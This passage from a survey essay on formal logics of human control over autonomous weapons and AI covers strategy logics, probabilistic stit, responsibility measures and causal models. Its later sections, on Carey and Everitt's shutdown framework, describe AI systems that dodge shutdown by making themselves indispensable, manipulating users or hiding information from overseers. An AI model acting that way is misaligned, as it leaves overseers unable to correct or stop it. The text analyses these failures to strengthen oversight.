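*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) adds costs and imprecise perception. Each action uses up part of a budget b that the agent cannot refill, and each proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. A strategy's value is the degree to which it achieves the goal on its worst path, and the formula takes the value of the best strategy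 within the budget and a bound on complexity. In one example, a drone and its carrier have to reach a rescue zone before a villain comes too close, with a complexity bound of 2 and an energy budget of 5.

The deadline fits this framework if seconds are the resource. A budget of 10 seconds is too small for reading, classifying and pressing, but 12 is enough. The budget never refills, though, so the framework suits a single window better than a whole shift, where each new alert brings its own 12 seconds.

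The degrees of truth are not probabilities. If "the target is hostile" has degree 0.8 and "the area is clear" has degree 0.6, the two together have degree 0.6. If these were the probabilities of independent events, the probability of both would be 0.48.

### What a computer can check

*Model checking* means computing whether a formula is true in a given model. With perfect information, a program can check ⟨⟨o⟩⟩G¬*strike* by elimination. It starts with the set of states without a strike, removes any state from which the operator cannot guarantee that the next state is also in the set, and repeats the removal until the set stops changing. For the weapon with the arming key, it starts with standby, armed and shut down. It removes armed, because the system might fire. Standby and shut down remain, so the requirement holds in standby.

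This procedure is fast if the input lists every state, but engineers usually describe a system by its variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables fit on a page but can produce over a billion states. How hard it is to check ATL therefore depends on how the system is described as well as on what the agents know.

| What agents can use | Every state listed | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| The full present state | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |
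| Present observations only | Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | P<sup>NEXP</sup>-complete |
| All their observations so far | Undecidable | Undecidable |

EXP-complete means that the worst cases take exponential time. Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> contains the problems a program could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions of the form "is there a strategy that passes this quick test?" P<sup>NEXP</sup> is similar, except that the strategy may take exponentially long to write down.

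The P<sup>NEXP</sup> result for objective ability is a 2026 correction by He and colleagues, who found errors in both halves of a 2015 proof by Huang, Chen and Su that the problem was NEXP-complete. The argument that the problem is NEXP-hard used a formula about a single step, for which checking is only PSPACE-complete. The argument that the problem is in NEXP relied on a computation that fits into a larger class. The new paper is a preprint, and its acknowledgements credit the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping on the proofs, so independent checking would be welcome.

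He and colleagues also show that even one-step questions about subjective ability are P<sup>NEXP</sup>-complete on compact descriptions. In the worst case, checking whether an operator knows which button to press now is therefore as hard as checking whether she can keep control all night.

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) cites the undecidability result for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall, and Dima and Țiplea proved the same for plain ATL in 2011. The difficulty comes from coalitions whose members observe different things, so there may be no algorithm for two operators in separate rooms. One does exist for a single operator with one goal, playing against everyone else, though it can take exponential time.

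Practical tools avoid some of these difficulties by simplifying the problem. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested their tool on an artificial model, checking whether a coalition could drive a counter to its maximum. By handling large sets of states at once, the tool checked over 3 million states in under an hour and a half. Their state-by-state version took more than 27 hours to check nearly 500,000. Both runs assumed perfect information and paths that end after a fixed number of steps.

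They also modelled two defenders protecting five servers from an attacker. The defenders could not see everything the attacker did, so the modellers restricted their actions according to how suspicious each server looked. The defenders needed a budget of 10 to 14 to guarantee protection, depending on how they judged suspicion. This restriction only approximates uniform strategies, because a defender's choice among the permitted actions may still depend on facts the defender cannot observe.

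In *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023) say that exact verification is infeasible for their networks of AI modules with partial observation, and use approximations instead.

### Certifying a real system

Certification may still be possible despite these limits, partly because perfect-information checks can reliably rule designs out. If an operator with perfect information has no strategy for answering two alerts in 12 seconds, no real operator has one. A certifier can therefore reject the design without considering what the operator observes or remembers. A positive result is much weaker evidence, because the strategy may depend on things a real operator can't see.

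Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, note that many security properties concern what unauthorised users are *unable* to do. If an intruder who sees everything cannot force a strike, neither can one who sees less. A certifier can therefore show that intruders lack a power by using the easier kind of model checking, which assumes they see everything. Showing that the operator has a power requires the harder kind, which accounts for what the operator cannot see.

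Much of that difficulty lies in finding a suitable bounded strategy, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies as the practical bottleneck in checking natural strategies. A manufacturer could remove this bottleneck by submitting the strategy with the weapon, as a short list of rules in the operator's manual. The certifier would only need to check that the rules use information the console displays, that they work against everything the system might do, and that trained people can follow them in time. The second check takes polynomial time if the model lists every state and the goal is simple, such as G¬*strike*. It can still be slow for a compactly described system, but a regulator can reasonably demand it. If no one can write down the strategy, it is hard to see how anyone could teach it to an operator.

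Trial runs cannot replace this analysis. Jamroga and colleagues observe that, when monitoring a running system, a finite record can be enough to refute a claim that something always holds, but never enough to confirm it. A thousand nights without an unwanted strike would not establish that the operator could have aborted at every moment, especially when nobody tried to.

Model checking covers only the behaviour that the model includes. ATL requires the operator's strategy to work against every action listed for the system, so a certifier need not predict which one the system will choose. But if the system can lock the console and the modeller has left that action out, the program will wrongly report that the operator can always abort.

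## Control when results are a matter of chance

Suppose the operator's abort link works with probability 0.95, and the system is already set to fire, so only an abort command can stop the strike. Because the link can fail, she cannot guarantee that the strike is stopped. ◊[o stit]¬*p* is therefore false, and she has no control over the strike under a definition that requires a guarantee. Probabilistic logics avoid this result, but anyone who uses them has to specify whose probabilities count and how high a chance of success is enough.

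### Seeing to it with a chance of success

Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, objects that stit logic assumes every choice succeeds. In his example, someone chooses to open a door, believing that nobody is behind it, while another person holds it shut from the other side. The person opening the door knows what she is choosing but is wrong about what the other person is choosing. Broersen therefore adds to a stit model the probabilities that each agent assigns to the other agents' simultaneous choices. One of these agents can be "nature", which in the console example determines whether the link works.

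An agent's *chance of success* for φ is the total probability she assigns to the next states in which φ is true, given the choice she is making. Agents choose independently, so the probability of each state is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. The new operator is:

- [i xstit<sup>≥c</sup>]φ is true at m/h when the choice that *i* makes on h has, by her own estimate, a chance of at least c of making φ true at the next moment.

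If the operator knows how reliable the link is, [o xstit<sup>≥0.95</sup>]¬*p* is true when she aborts. If the button is disconnected, the formula holds only when the probability threshold *c*, here 0.95, is lowered to 0. When *c* = 1, the formula is equivalent to the earlier, non-probabilistic guarantee, because Broersen requires agents to assign a nonzero probability to everything the other agents can do.

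If she aborts and the link fails, [o xstit<sup>≥0.95</sup>]¬*p* ∧ X*p* is true. Her choice had a 95% chance of preventing the strike, but the strike happened anyway. Ordinary stit logic cannot describe a failed action this way, because in that logic seeing to φ implies φ.

But a high chance of success isn't always the agent's doing. Suppose the system instead fires at random with probability 0.05. If the operator presses *continue*, the chance of no strike is still 0.95, so she counts as seeing to it with probability 0.95 that there is no strike. Agents got the same kind of false credit for settled outcomes under the Chellas operator.

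### Trying to prevent a strike

Broersen's definition of an attempt compares the agent's choices with one another:

- [i xatt]φ is true at m/h when no choice open to *i* has a higher chance of success for φ than the one she makes on h, and at least one has a lower chance.

This removes the false credit for *continue*. When the system fires one time in twenty, choosing *continue* is not an attempt to prevent a strike, because *abort* would raise the chance of avoiding one from 0.95 to 0.9975. But an attempt can be very unlikely to succeed. Broersen points out that buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot. Likewise, an operator who presses *abort* is attempting to prevent the strike even if her link works only one time in a hundred, so making an attempt does not show that she has control.

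The definition has an odd consequence for the operator at the console with the hidden mode. If she thinks both modes equally likely, the left and right buttons have the same chance of aborting the strike. Since neither has a lower chance than the other, pressing either one doesn't count as attempting to stop the strike, even if she desperately wants to stop it. *A logic of intention and attempt* (Lorini and Herzig 2008) instead connects attempts with intentions. According to Broersen, it focuses on attempts as mental actions that affect the world only indirectly. That seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "trying". The practical advantage of Broersen's definition is that an inquiry can apply it without establishing what the operator wanted.

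Failed attempts are also evidence about abilities, but weaker evidence than they may seem. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) follows Kenny in defining ability as the power to bring something about when one tries, and counts any failed attempt as a disconfirmation. That is reasonable if having the ability guarantees success. But a link that works 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in twenty tests. An inspector can't tell from a single failure whether the link works 95% of the time or 5%.

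### Objective chance and degree of belief

Broersen's probabilities are the agent's beliefs. Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, uses objective chances instead. He gives every possible world a positive weight. In the notation used so far, his clause is:

- [i stit<sup>=k</sup>]φ is true at a world when the φ-worlds in the cell that *i* chooses there carry a fraction k of that cell's total weight.

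If the *abort* cell contains two worlds, one of weight 95 where the link works and one of weight 5 where it fails, then aborting has a 0.95 chance of preventing the strike, whatever the operator believes.

The objective chance of an outcome and her degree of belief in it differ when she is unsure about her equipment. Suppose she is 90% sure that the hidden-mode console is in mode 1, where the left button aborts. If she is right, pressing left has an objective chance of 0.95 of aborting the strike, and if she is wrong, the chance is 0. Her degree of belief that it will abort is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This is an average of the chances she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and no button on the console actually has that chance. *Time, Chance, and Action* (2013) reports that philosophers generally agree that some such constraint connects beliefs about chances with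 the chances themselves, but do not agree on exactly which.

The link therefore meets a threshold of 0.9, but the operator's degree of belief does not. A light showing the console's mode would fix this without any change to the link. But an operator who is 99% sure of mode 1 when the console is in mode 2 has a degree of belief of about 0.94 and no chance of aborting with the left button. If a regulation set a threshold only for the operator's confidence, a manufacturer could meet it by making operators overconfident. It would be safer to require both a high objective chance and an operator whose confidence matches the evidence.

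Broersen's logic does not quite fit this example, because its probabilities concern what other agents choose at the same moment, and the technician set the mode earlier. One can let "nature" choose the mode when the operator presses the button, but the model then treats the mode as undecided when it has already been set.

### Strategies that probably work

Probabilistic ATL adds chance to the logic of strategies. As *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* presents it, a combination of actions leads to each possible next state with some probability, and agents may also randomise their own actions. The central clause is:

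- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩<sup>≥d</sup>γ is true in a state when C has a strategy such that, whatever strategies the other agents follow, γ comes true with probability at least d.

The superscript now limits a probability, not the complexity of a strategy. The paper applies the logic to a research rocket that can climb to 150 km, to determine whether its flight control can keep it within safe bounds with at least a given probability. The rocket's safety measures include an emergency engine cut-off.

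Probabilistic ATL assigns probabilities to the behaviour of the equipment and the environment, but the strategy must still work against the worst that other agents can do. Suppose the operator thinks the interceptor fires half the time. Broersen's definition then gives her a 0.975 chance of preventing a strike by aborting. Probabilistic ATL gives 0.95, her chance if the interceptor does fire. The lower figure is more prudent when the other agent is an enemy or unpredictable software. Under this worst-case requirement, statistics about past rocket launches affect the result only if the modeller treats launches as chance events. If she does, and alerts overlap on 2% of nights, an operator who can cope with anything except an overlap has a strategy for answering every alert on a given night with probability 0.98.

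Like ordinary ATL, the logic has an objective and a subjective version. At the hidden-mode console, the operator has the objective ability to abort with probability 0.95. The subjective version requires a single strategy that reaches the bound in both modes, so the best she can do is toss a coin, which gives her a 0.475 chance in either mode. This version ignores the fact that she is 90% sure which mode the console is in.

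With perfect equipment, an operator who could abort at every step also had a strategy for preventing every strike. When equipment can fail, a high chance of aborting at each step does not imply a high chance of preventing every strike over a whole night. Suppose each abort cancels only one engagement, and the system starts thirty in a night. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩<sup>≥1</sup>G⟨⟨o⟩⟩<sup>≥0.95</sup>X *aborted* can be true, so she always has a 95% chance of aborting at the next step. Yet if the link's failures are independent, her chance of stopping all thirty strikes is only about 21%.

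### Control over each and control over all

One could define control as a probability of success above some threshold, say 0.9. The operator then controls whether any single engagement ends without a strike, since her chance of stopping the strike is 0.95. She also controls whether two independent engagements both end without a strike, since 0.95² = 0.9025. With three, her chance of stopping every strike falls to about 0.857, so she has control over each engagement but not over all three together.

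Guarantees don't behave like this, because an agent who guarantees φ and guarantees ψ also guarantees both. Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, gives the weaker principle that replaces this one, for c + k > 1:

[i xstit<sup>≥c</sup>]φ ∧ [i xstit<sup>≥k</sup>]ψ → [i xstit<sup>≥c+k−1</sup>] (φ ∧ ψ)

For two aborts this ensures a chance of at least 0.90, and for three at least 0.85, however the failures are related.

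Whether a design passes can depend on how the commands' failures are related. Suppose all three commands go through one link that either works all night or fails all night. The chance of stopping all three strikes is then 0.95, which passes. But there is a 5% chance that all three strikes go ahead, compared with one in 8,000 for independent links. A threshold for the chance of stopping every strike therefore favours the design with the greater risk of the worst outcome.

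Anyone who sets a threshold also has to say whether it applies to an engagement, a night or a whole deployment. An operator needs a link that works about 99.65% of the time to have a 0.9 chance of stopping all of thirty independent strikes.

### Who sets the threshold, and for how much harm

The logic does not supply the number. Broersen defines a moral obligation to choose an action with at least a chance k of achieving φ as

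□(¬[o xstit<sup>≥k</sup>]φ → [o xstit<sup>≥1</sup>]*Viol*)

where *Viol* means that the agent has violated a code. If she makes a choice with a lower chance, she is in violation even if by luck φ comes about. Broersen does not spell out the code, which is where k would come from.

A badly placed threshold can create a duty that nobody can fulfil. If k is 0.99 and the link works 95% of the time, the operator violates the duty whichever button she presses. The threshold would make more sense as a duty on whoever builds or buys the link. Broersen also defines an obligation to *attempt* φ, which suits the operator better. She can fulfil it with whatever equipment she has, as long as one of her choices is better than another.

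Whether the threshold should depend on the size of the harm is harder to settle. A 5% failure rate seems worse for a strike that would kill a hundred people than for one that would kill one. For the expected number of deaths to be the same, the link for the larger strike could fail only 0.05% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the decision to strike. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses a formula from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines pick out signals from noise. In this formula, the evidence someone needs before acting depends on how common real signals are and how bad each kind of mistake is. For a weapon, this means striking only when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds r/(1 + r), where r is the loss from a wrongful strike divided by the loss from wrongly holding fire.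 If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

In the numerical example in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, r is only 2/3, so a rational operator would engage anything at least 40% likely to be a target. The paper reports that its general conclusions do not depend on this value, but a rule for a real weapon would depend on it. The paper also notes that operators, designers and the organisation that deploys the weapon may value the outcomes differently, so a threshold built into the software may not reflect the operator's judgment.

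Greater potential harm justifies requiring more reliable controls, but it seems a weaker reason to change the definition of control. If the definition depended on harm, an operator could have control over a small warhead but not a large one, even though the same button stops both equally often. It would be clearer to report the console's chance of stopping a warhead and have the law require a higher chance when more is at stake.

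### Measuring the human's share

Graded measures avoid a cut-off. One approach measures how much the agent's choice changes the chance of the outcome. In Streit's example, two people must each shoot at a victim and can load either a blank or a bullet. One bullet might kill, and two certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies. Neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival alone, but both meet Streit's test for responsibility because each could have made the death less likely by loading a blank.

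*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) likewise measures each decision's contribution to a bad outcome as an increase in probability, between 0 and 1. It assigns no probabilities to other people's choices, partly because these are hard to assess objectively and partly because an agent could use them as an excuse. At the console, if the system fires, pressing *continue* instead of *abort* raises the chance of a strike from 0.05 to 1, an increase of 0.95. If the system holds fire, there is no increase. The measure is in effect a graded version of two-way control, given what the system does.

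Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures how far the human, rather than the automation, determines outcomes over many cases:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

For a weapon, Z is whether the system engages a target and Y is the system's classification of that target. H(Z) is the *entropy* of Z, −Σ p(z) log<sub>2</sub> p(z), which measures in bits how uncertain Z is. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after learning Y. The human's share is 0 if the system's output Y determines the result Z, and 1 if the two are independent.

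Suppose the system recommends a strike in half of all cases and the operator has the final say. If she always follows the advice, Y, then it determines the outcome, Z, so H(Z | Y) = 0. Since H(Z) is 1 bit, her share of control, H(Z | Y)/H(Z), is 0. If she departs from the advice at random one time in ten, her share is 0.47. If she ignores it and tosses a coin, her share is 1.

A score of 0 seems right for the person in Article 36's example who fires whenever a light comes on. But an operator who examined every recommendation and happened to agree with all of them would also score 0, even though she could have stopped every strike. The coin-tosser gets the maximum score. ResQu therefore measures how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the human, and an operator can use good judgment without adding any variation. An operator who aborts every time has no score, because H(Z) is 0 and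 the formula divides by it.

Unreliable equipment can also distort the score. The model assumes no noise inside the combined system, so it attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the human. If the operator always follows the advice but the communication link fails to deliver 5% of her abort commands, the formula gives her a share of about 14%, all of which is due to the link. To avoid this, the modeller has to count the link's state as part of the automation.

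The model predicts that when operator and system have the same priorities, the operator's share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is to the difference between targets and non-targets. If the system is three times as sensitive, her predicted share is under 10%. It rises to between 40% and 50% if the two differ more than tenfold in how much evidence they require, because she then has reason to distrust the system's advice. If time is ignored, the score is the same whether she is in the loop or on the loop.

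### Testing the measure on people

In the first of two experiments, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students at Tel Aviv University to act as quality inspectors. Each saw rectangles of varying length and had to reject the "defective" items, which were longer on average. A red or green light showed an automatic system's classification. Half of the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, so their own accuracy varied. Everyone did 100 trials with a system that classified 87% of items correctly and 100 with one that classified 69% correctly. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

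The table compares the average human share with the share the model predicts for someone who makes the best use of the light.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions are fairly close except in the second row, where students relied on their own judgment far more than they should have. With the accurate system, they performed worse than the system would have alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A regulation that required a minimum human share would have rewarded them for lowering performance. But the systems in the experiment had a fixed accuracy, which students could learn from feedback after every trial. In the field, a system may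 start to fail in a new way, and an operator's reluctance to follow it could then be valuable.

### Where each test misleads

The next table applies the tests to the operator's control over preventing strikes at several consoles. When the button is connected, a strike occurs unless she stops it. In the first three rows, she always follows the system's advice. In the ResQu column, the link counts as part of the automation.

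| Console | Guarantee? | Chance of at least 0.9? | Most she can add to the chance | ResQu share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect button | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Link works 95% of the time | No | Yes | 0.95 | 0 |
| Same link, three strikes to stop | No | No | 0.857 | 0 |
| Disconnected button, system fires one time in twenty | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect button, pressed at random | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

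Requiring a guarantee that the operator can abort is too strict when the only problem is a faulty wire, but it helps identify systems that can lock their operators out. Suppose a system locks the console in 5% of engagements. The abort button then works as often, on average, as it would over a link that works 95% of the time, so both meet a threshold of 0.9. But if the system can choose when to lock the console, it may do so exactly when the operator most needs to abort. Probabilistic ATL can distinguish the lockout from the faulty link, as long as the modeller represents the lockout as the system's choice, not an accident.

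The threshold test's worst error is that a disconnected button passes it, because strikes are rare anyway. The change in chance avoids this error and seems the best of these measures of the operator's power over a single outcome. It doesn't show whether she used that power, or whether it made a difference on a particular night. If she aborts when the system was going to hold anyway, she has made a strike less likely, but there would have been no strike whatever she did. Hiller and colleagues treat causing an outcome and raising its probability as separate grounds for responsibility, because either can occur without the other.

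## Making a causal difference to the outcome

We can know how much an operator can change the chance of a strike without knowing whether she changed the outcome in a particular case. If she aborts and the system also holds fire, either choice alone is enough to guarantee that there is no strike, so it is unclear whether she caused that outcome. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

### When either choice was enough

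According to the deliberative stit operator, both agents prevented a strike, but the usual legal test gives the opposite answer. Under this *but-for test*, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If the human operator had continued, the system would still have held fire, and if the system had fired, her abort would still have stopped the strike. Neither choice therefore counts as a cause, even though both agents guaranteed the outcome.

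Stit has trouble with a different case, from Canavotto's *Where Responsibility Takes You* (2020). Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have spoiled the shot by hitting Alice's arm, stands frozen with fear. A jury would conclude that Alice killed Dan, but under standard stit she did not see to his death, because Beth could have prevented it. Likewise, when the operator at the console continues and the system fires, stit implies that neither agent saw to the strike.

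In *Causal Agency and Responsibility*, Baltag, Canavotto and Smets (2021) add causal tests to stit to deal with such cases. These include the but-for test and the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from legal theory. An action passes the NESS test if it belongs to a set of performed actions that guarantees the outcome, and no smaller part of that set guarantees it.

| History | Outcome | Who sees to it (stit) | But-for causes | NESS causes |
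|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue/fire | Strike | Neither agent alone | Continuing, firing | Continuing, firing |
| Continue/hold | No strike | The system | Holding | Holding |
| Abort/fire | No strike | The operator | Aborting | Aborting |
| Abort/hold | No strike | Each of them | None | Aborting, holding |

Only the NESS test gives a sensible answer in every row. But passing it is not enough for causal responsibility in this logic, because Beth's standing still also passes, since Dan would have lived if she had moved. The logic also requires the outcome to be an *expected* result of the action, meaning one that would follow if nobody interfered with the action. The modeller must specify which actions interfere with, or *oppose*, which others. Hitting Alice's arm opposes her shooting, so it is set aside when working out the expected result of shooting, which is Dan's death. Dan's death is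 not an expected result of Beth's standing still.

An agent is *plainly* responsible for an outcome if her action was a NESS cause of it and was expected to result in it, the outcome was not already settled, and she could have acted otherwise. She is *strongly* responsible if her action was also a but-for cause. When the operator aborts and the system holds, she is plainly but not strongly responsible for there being no strike.

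Both notions are useful. Suppose she aborts a hundred times in a year, and in ninety of those cases the system would not have fired anyway. Under strong responsibility, she prevented ten strikes, which is the number an army needs to judge how much safety she adds. An inquiry into whether she did her job should probably credit her with all hundred aborts.

The verdict on an actual strike depends more on how the modeller describes the operator's action. If aborting opposes firing and nothing opposes continuing, a strike is the expected result of firing but not of continuing, since the system might hold. The system is then strongly responsible for the strike and the operator, like Beth, is not responsible at all. If we instead describe her action as *ordering an attack*, and count holding as opposition to the order, she is strongly responsible too. Canavotto defends this dependence because it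 separates telling a causal story from justifying it. That is reasonable in a logic, but a manufacturer could exploit the same dependence in a regulation by relabelling a button.

### What the system would have done

The but-for test above relied on the assumption that the system would have held no matter what the operator did. A *structural causal model* makes such assumptions explicit. It consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of other variables or background factors outside the model. An *intervention*, written do(C = 1), replaces the equation for C with C = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged.

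Let C be 1 if the operator continues, F be 1 if the system fires, and P be 1 if there is a strike, so that P = C × F. If nothing connects C to F and the system holds, it still holds under the intervention do(C = 1), and there is no strike. Suppose instead that the operator acts first and the system holds because it received the abort, so that F = C. Then do(C = 1) also makes the system fire, and her abort passes the but-for test. In both cases, the log would show an abort, a hold and no strike.

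Stit assumes that agents choose independently, so it needs a second moment to represent a system that reacts to the operator. Streit notes that stit logics allow some counterfactual reasoning but cannot encode everything that structural causal models can.

### Will the system stop, and will she ask it to?

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use causal models to define when a person controls an AI system that she may need to shut down. They add *decision* variables, which have no equation until someone chooses a *policy*, a rule that fixes each decision from the information available at the time, and *utility* variables, which measure how good the outcome is. A *shutdown problem* contains this chain:

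D<sub>1</sub> → H → D<sub>2</sub> → S → U

D<sub>1</sub> is the system's first action, such as choosing what to display. H is the human's instruction, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. D<sub>2</sub> is the system's decision whether to comply, S = 0 means the system shuts down, and U is the human's utility. Separating D<sub>2</sub> from S allows for a system that tries to stop but can't, perhaps because it has handed its work to other programs.

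Three conditions together make a system *shutdown instructable*:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, for whatever reason, the system shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** whenever E[U | *info*] < E[U<sub>S=0</sub> | *info*], H = 0. Here *info* is what the human can observe, and U<sub>S=0</sub> is the utility she would get if the system shut down. If shutdown would be better on average than what is going to happen, she requests it. The system has to *ensure* vigilance, which means acting so that she is vigilant with probability 1.
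- **Caution:** E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

Obedience resembles the operator's ability to abort, but vigilance has no counterpart in the ability logics, because it concerns whether she *uses* that ability when she should.

Without the caution condition, a system could obey every shutdown request but avoid receiving any by making itself indispensable. For example, if an army buys an interceptor and then scraps its shelters and older defences, shutting the interceptor down would be a disaster. Even a vigilant operator would then tolerate a good deal of bad behaviour before requesting a shutdown.

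How much the caution condition requires depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a night with no rockets, every interceptor that defends a town under fire may fail the condition, since people would die if it were shut down. If the baseline is how the town would have fared had nobody bought the interceptor, an ordinary interceptor passes, but one that replaced the town's shelters fails, because without it the town would still have them. The second baseline seems closer to the condition's purpose, but it requires an estimate of what the army would otherwise have done.

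### Which properties secure which

Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if its expected utility for the human is at least 0, and they prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof divides the situations the human may observe into two kinds. Where shutdown would be better than letting the system proceed, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient system complies, so she gets the utility of shutdown. In all other situations, she does at least that well whether or not the system shuts down. Her expected utility is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which is at least 0 by the caution condition.

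A *shutdown aligned* system shuts down whenever shutdown would be better given what the human can observe, whether or not she requests it. If the system is also cautious, it is guaranteed to be beneficial, by the same argument without the step about her request. Every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, but not the other way round.

Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. The two distortions cancel out, so it still shuts down whenever it should. The chatbot is shutdown aligned and serves her well, but she is hardly in control of it.

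*Non-obstruction* captures what is missing, which is how the human would fare if she changed her mind. A system is non-obstructive for some range of changes in her values and behaviour if, after any of those changes, she would do at least as well with the system as by shutting it down. The chatbot fails this condition because, if the user came to care only about being obeyed, her expected utility would be −1 with the chatbot, compared with 0 for shutdown.

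| Properties of the system | Beneficial? | Non-obstructive? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient, ensures vigilance, cautious | Yes | Yes |
| Obedient, ensures vigilance | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Shutdown aligned, cautious | Yes | Not guaranteed |

The last column covers only changes that leave the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive for all such changes exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. These conditions are sufficient because do(H = 0) overrides her decision, so obedience holds under any change in how she decides, and the argument about benefit completes the proof. They are necessary because, if the system might disobey or let her vigilance lapse, one can construct a change in her values that makes that failure arbitrarily bad.

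An indispensable system can therefore be non-obstructive, because it leaves the human at least as well off as shutting it down would. But this is true only because the system has made shutdown so bad for the human.

Suppose a system is cautious, does not always shut down, reliably stops when it decides to, and is unsure enough of the human's values. It can then be shutdown aligned, meaning that it shuts down at the right times, only if it keeps her vigilant and follows the requests she actually makes. This is a weaker form of instructability because it covers only requests she would make while vigilant.

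### A vigilant operator who sees nothing

Carey and Everitt say that a cautious system that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. This seems too strong. Suppose a strike is worth 1 if the target is hostile and −9 if the target is a civilian, and not striking is worth 0. The target is hostile in 95% of cases. The system would always fire, and it hides the camera image from the operator. Her expected utility from letting it continue is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, compared with 0 from aborting, so she can let it continue every time and still count as vigilant.

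The system is also obedient and cautious, so it is shutdown instructable. Yet it strikes every civilian target, and the operator would have aborted those strikes if she had seen the image. Even Article 36's operator, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, can be vigilant if the light is right often enough. An operator who aborts every time also counts as vigilant, however little she knows. This definition of vigilance compares averages given what the operator can see, so it needs a separate requirement about what she must be able to see.

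The three conditions would also be hard to build into a system. Carey and Everitt analyse three existing proposals. Two remove the system's incentive to influence the request, and the third has the system learn the human's values from her behaviour. All three secure instructability only under strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt propose training a system to maximise reward subject to the three conditions, but two of these, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that a designer who had that function could simply maximise it. The definitions are more useful as a target for approximate methods than as conditions to implement directly.

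### What the overseer must bring

Vigilance treats the human as a black box that either requests shutdown at the right time or doesn't. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look inside the box. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can exert sufficient causal influence on the system or its effects, especially on the risk.
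- **Epistemic access:** she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation.
- **Self-control:** she can decide for any course of action in that situation and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions:** her intentions fit her role.

On this account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, she can carry out that action, she knows about both the risk and the action, and she wants to avert the risk.

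Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does nothing a *pseudo-option*, because the overseer seems able to influence the system but can't make a relevant difference. The same is true if an organisation ignores her interventions by default, even if her button works. In both cases she lacks causal power. She also lacks it under the deliberative stit formula ◊[o dstit]¬*p*. By contrast, a disconnected button met a bare threshold on the chance of no strike because strikes were rare.

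Epistemic access is close to know-how but less demanding, because an overseer may be ignorant of some aspects of her situation as long as she knows enough for her purpose. Self-control has no counterpart in the logics covered so far, which assume that an agent can make any choice in the model. A real overseer may be unable to choose *abort*, even though the model includes it, because she is exhausted or so bored by a reliable machine that her attention drifts.

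Intentions matter because someone with all the other qualities can use them badly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Similarly, an operator at the console who wants to hit civilians still has her veto and may know exactly how to use it.

Sterz and colleagues call the vagueness of words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" essential, because a factory robot and an admissions system need different kinds of intervention. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is fair for a general account, but an inspector still needs a standard for each kind of system. The formal definitions could help set that standard, for instance by specifying which outcome the person overseeing the system must know how to prevent, and within how many seconds.

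Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control suffice for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) defines responsibility within causal models.

### A gate or a switch

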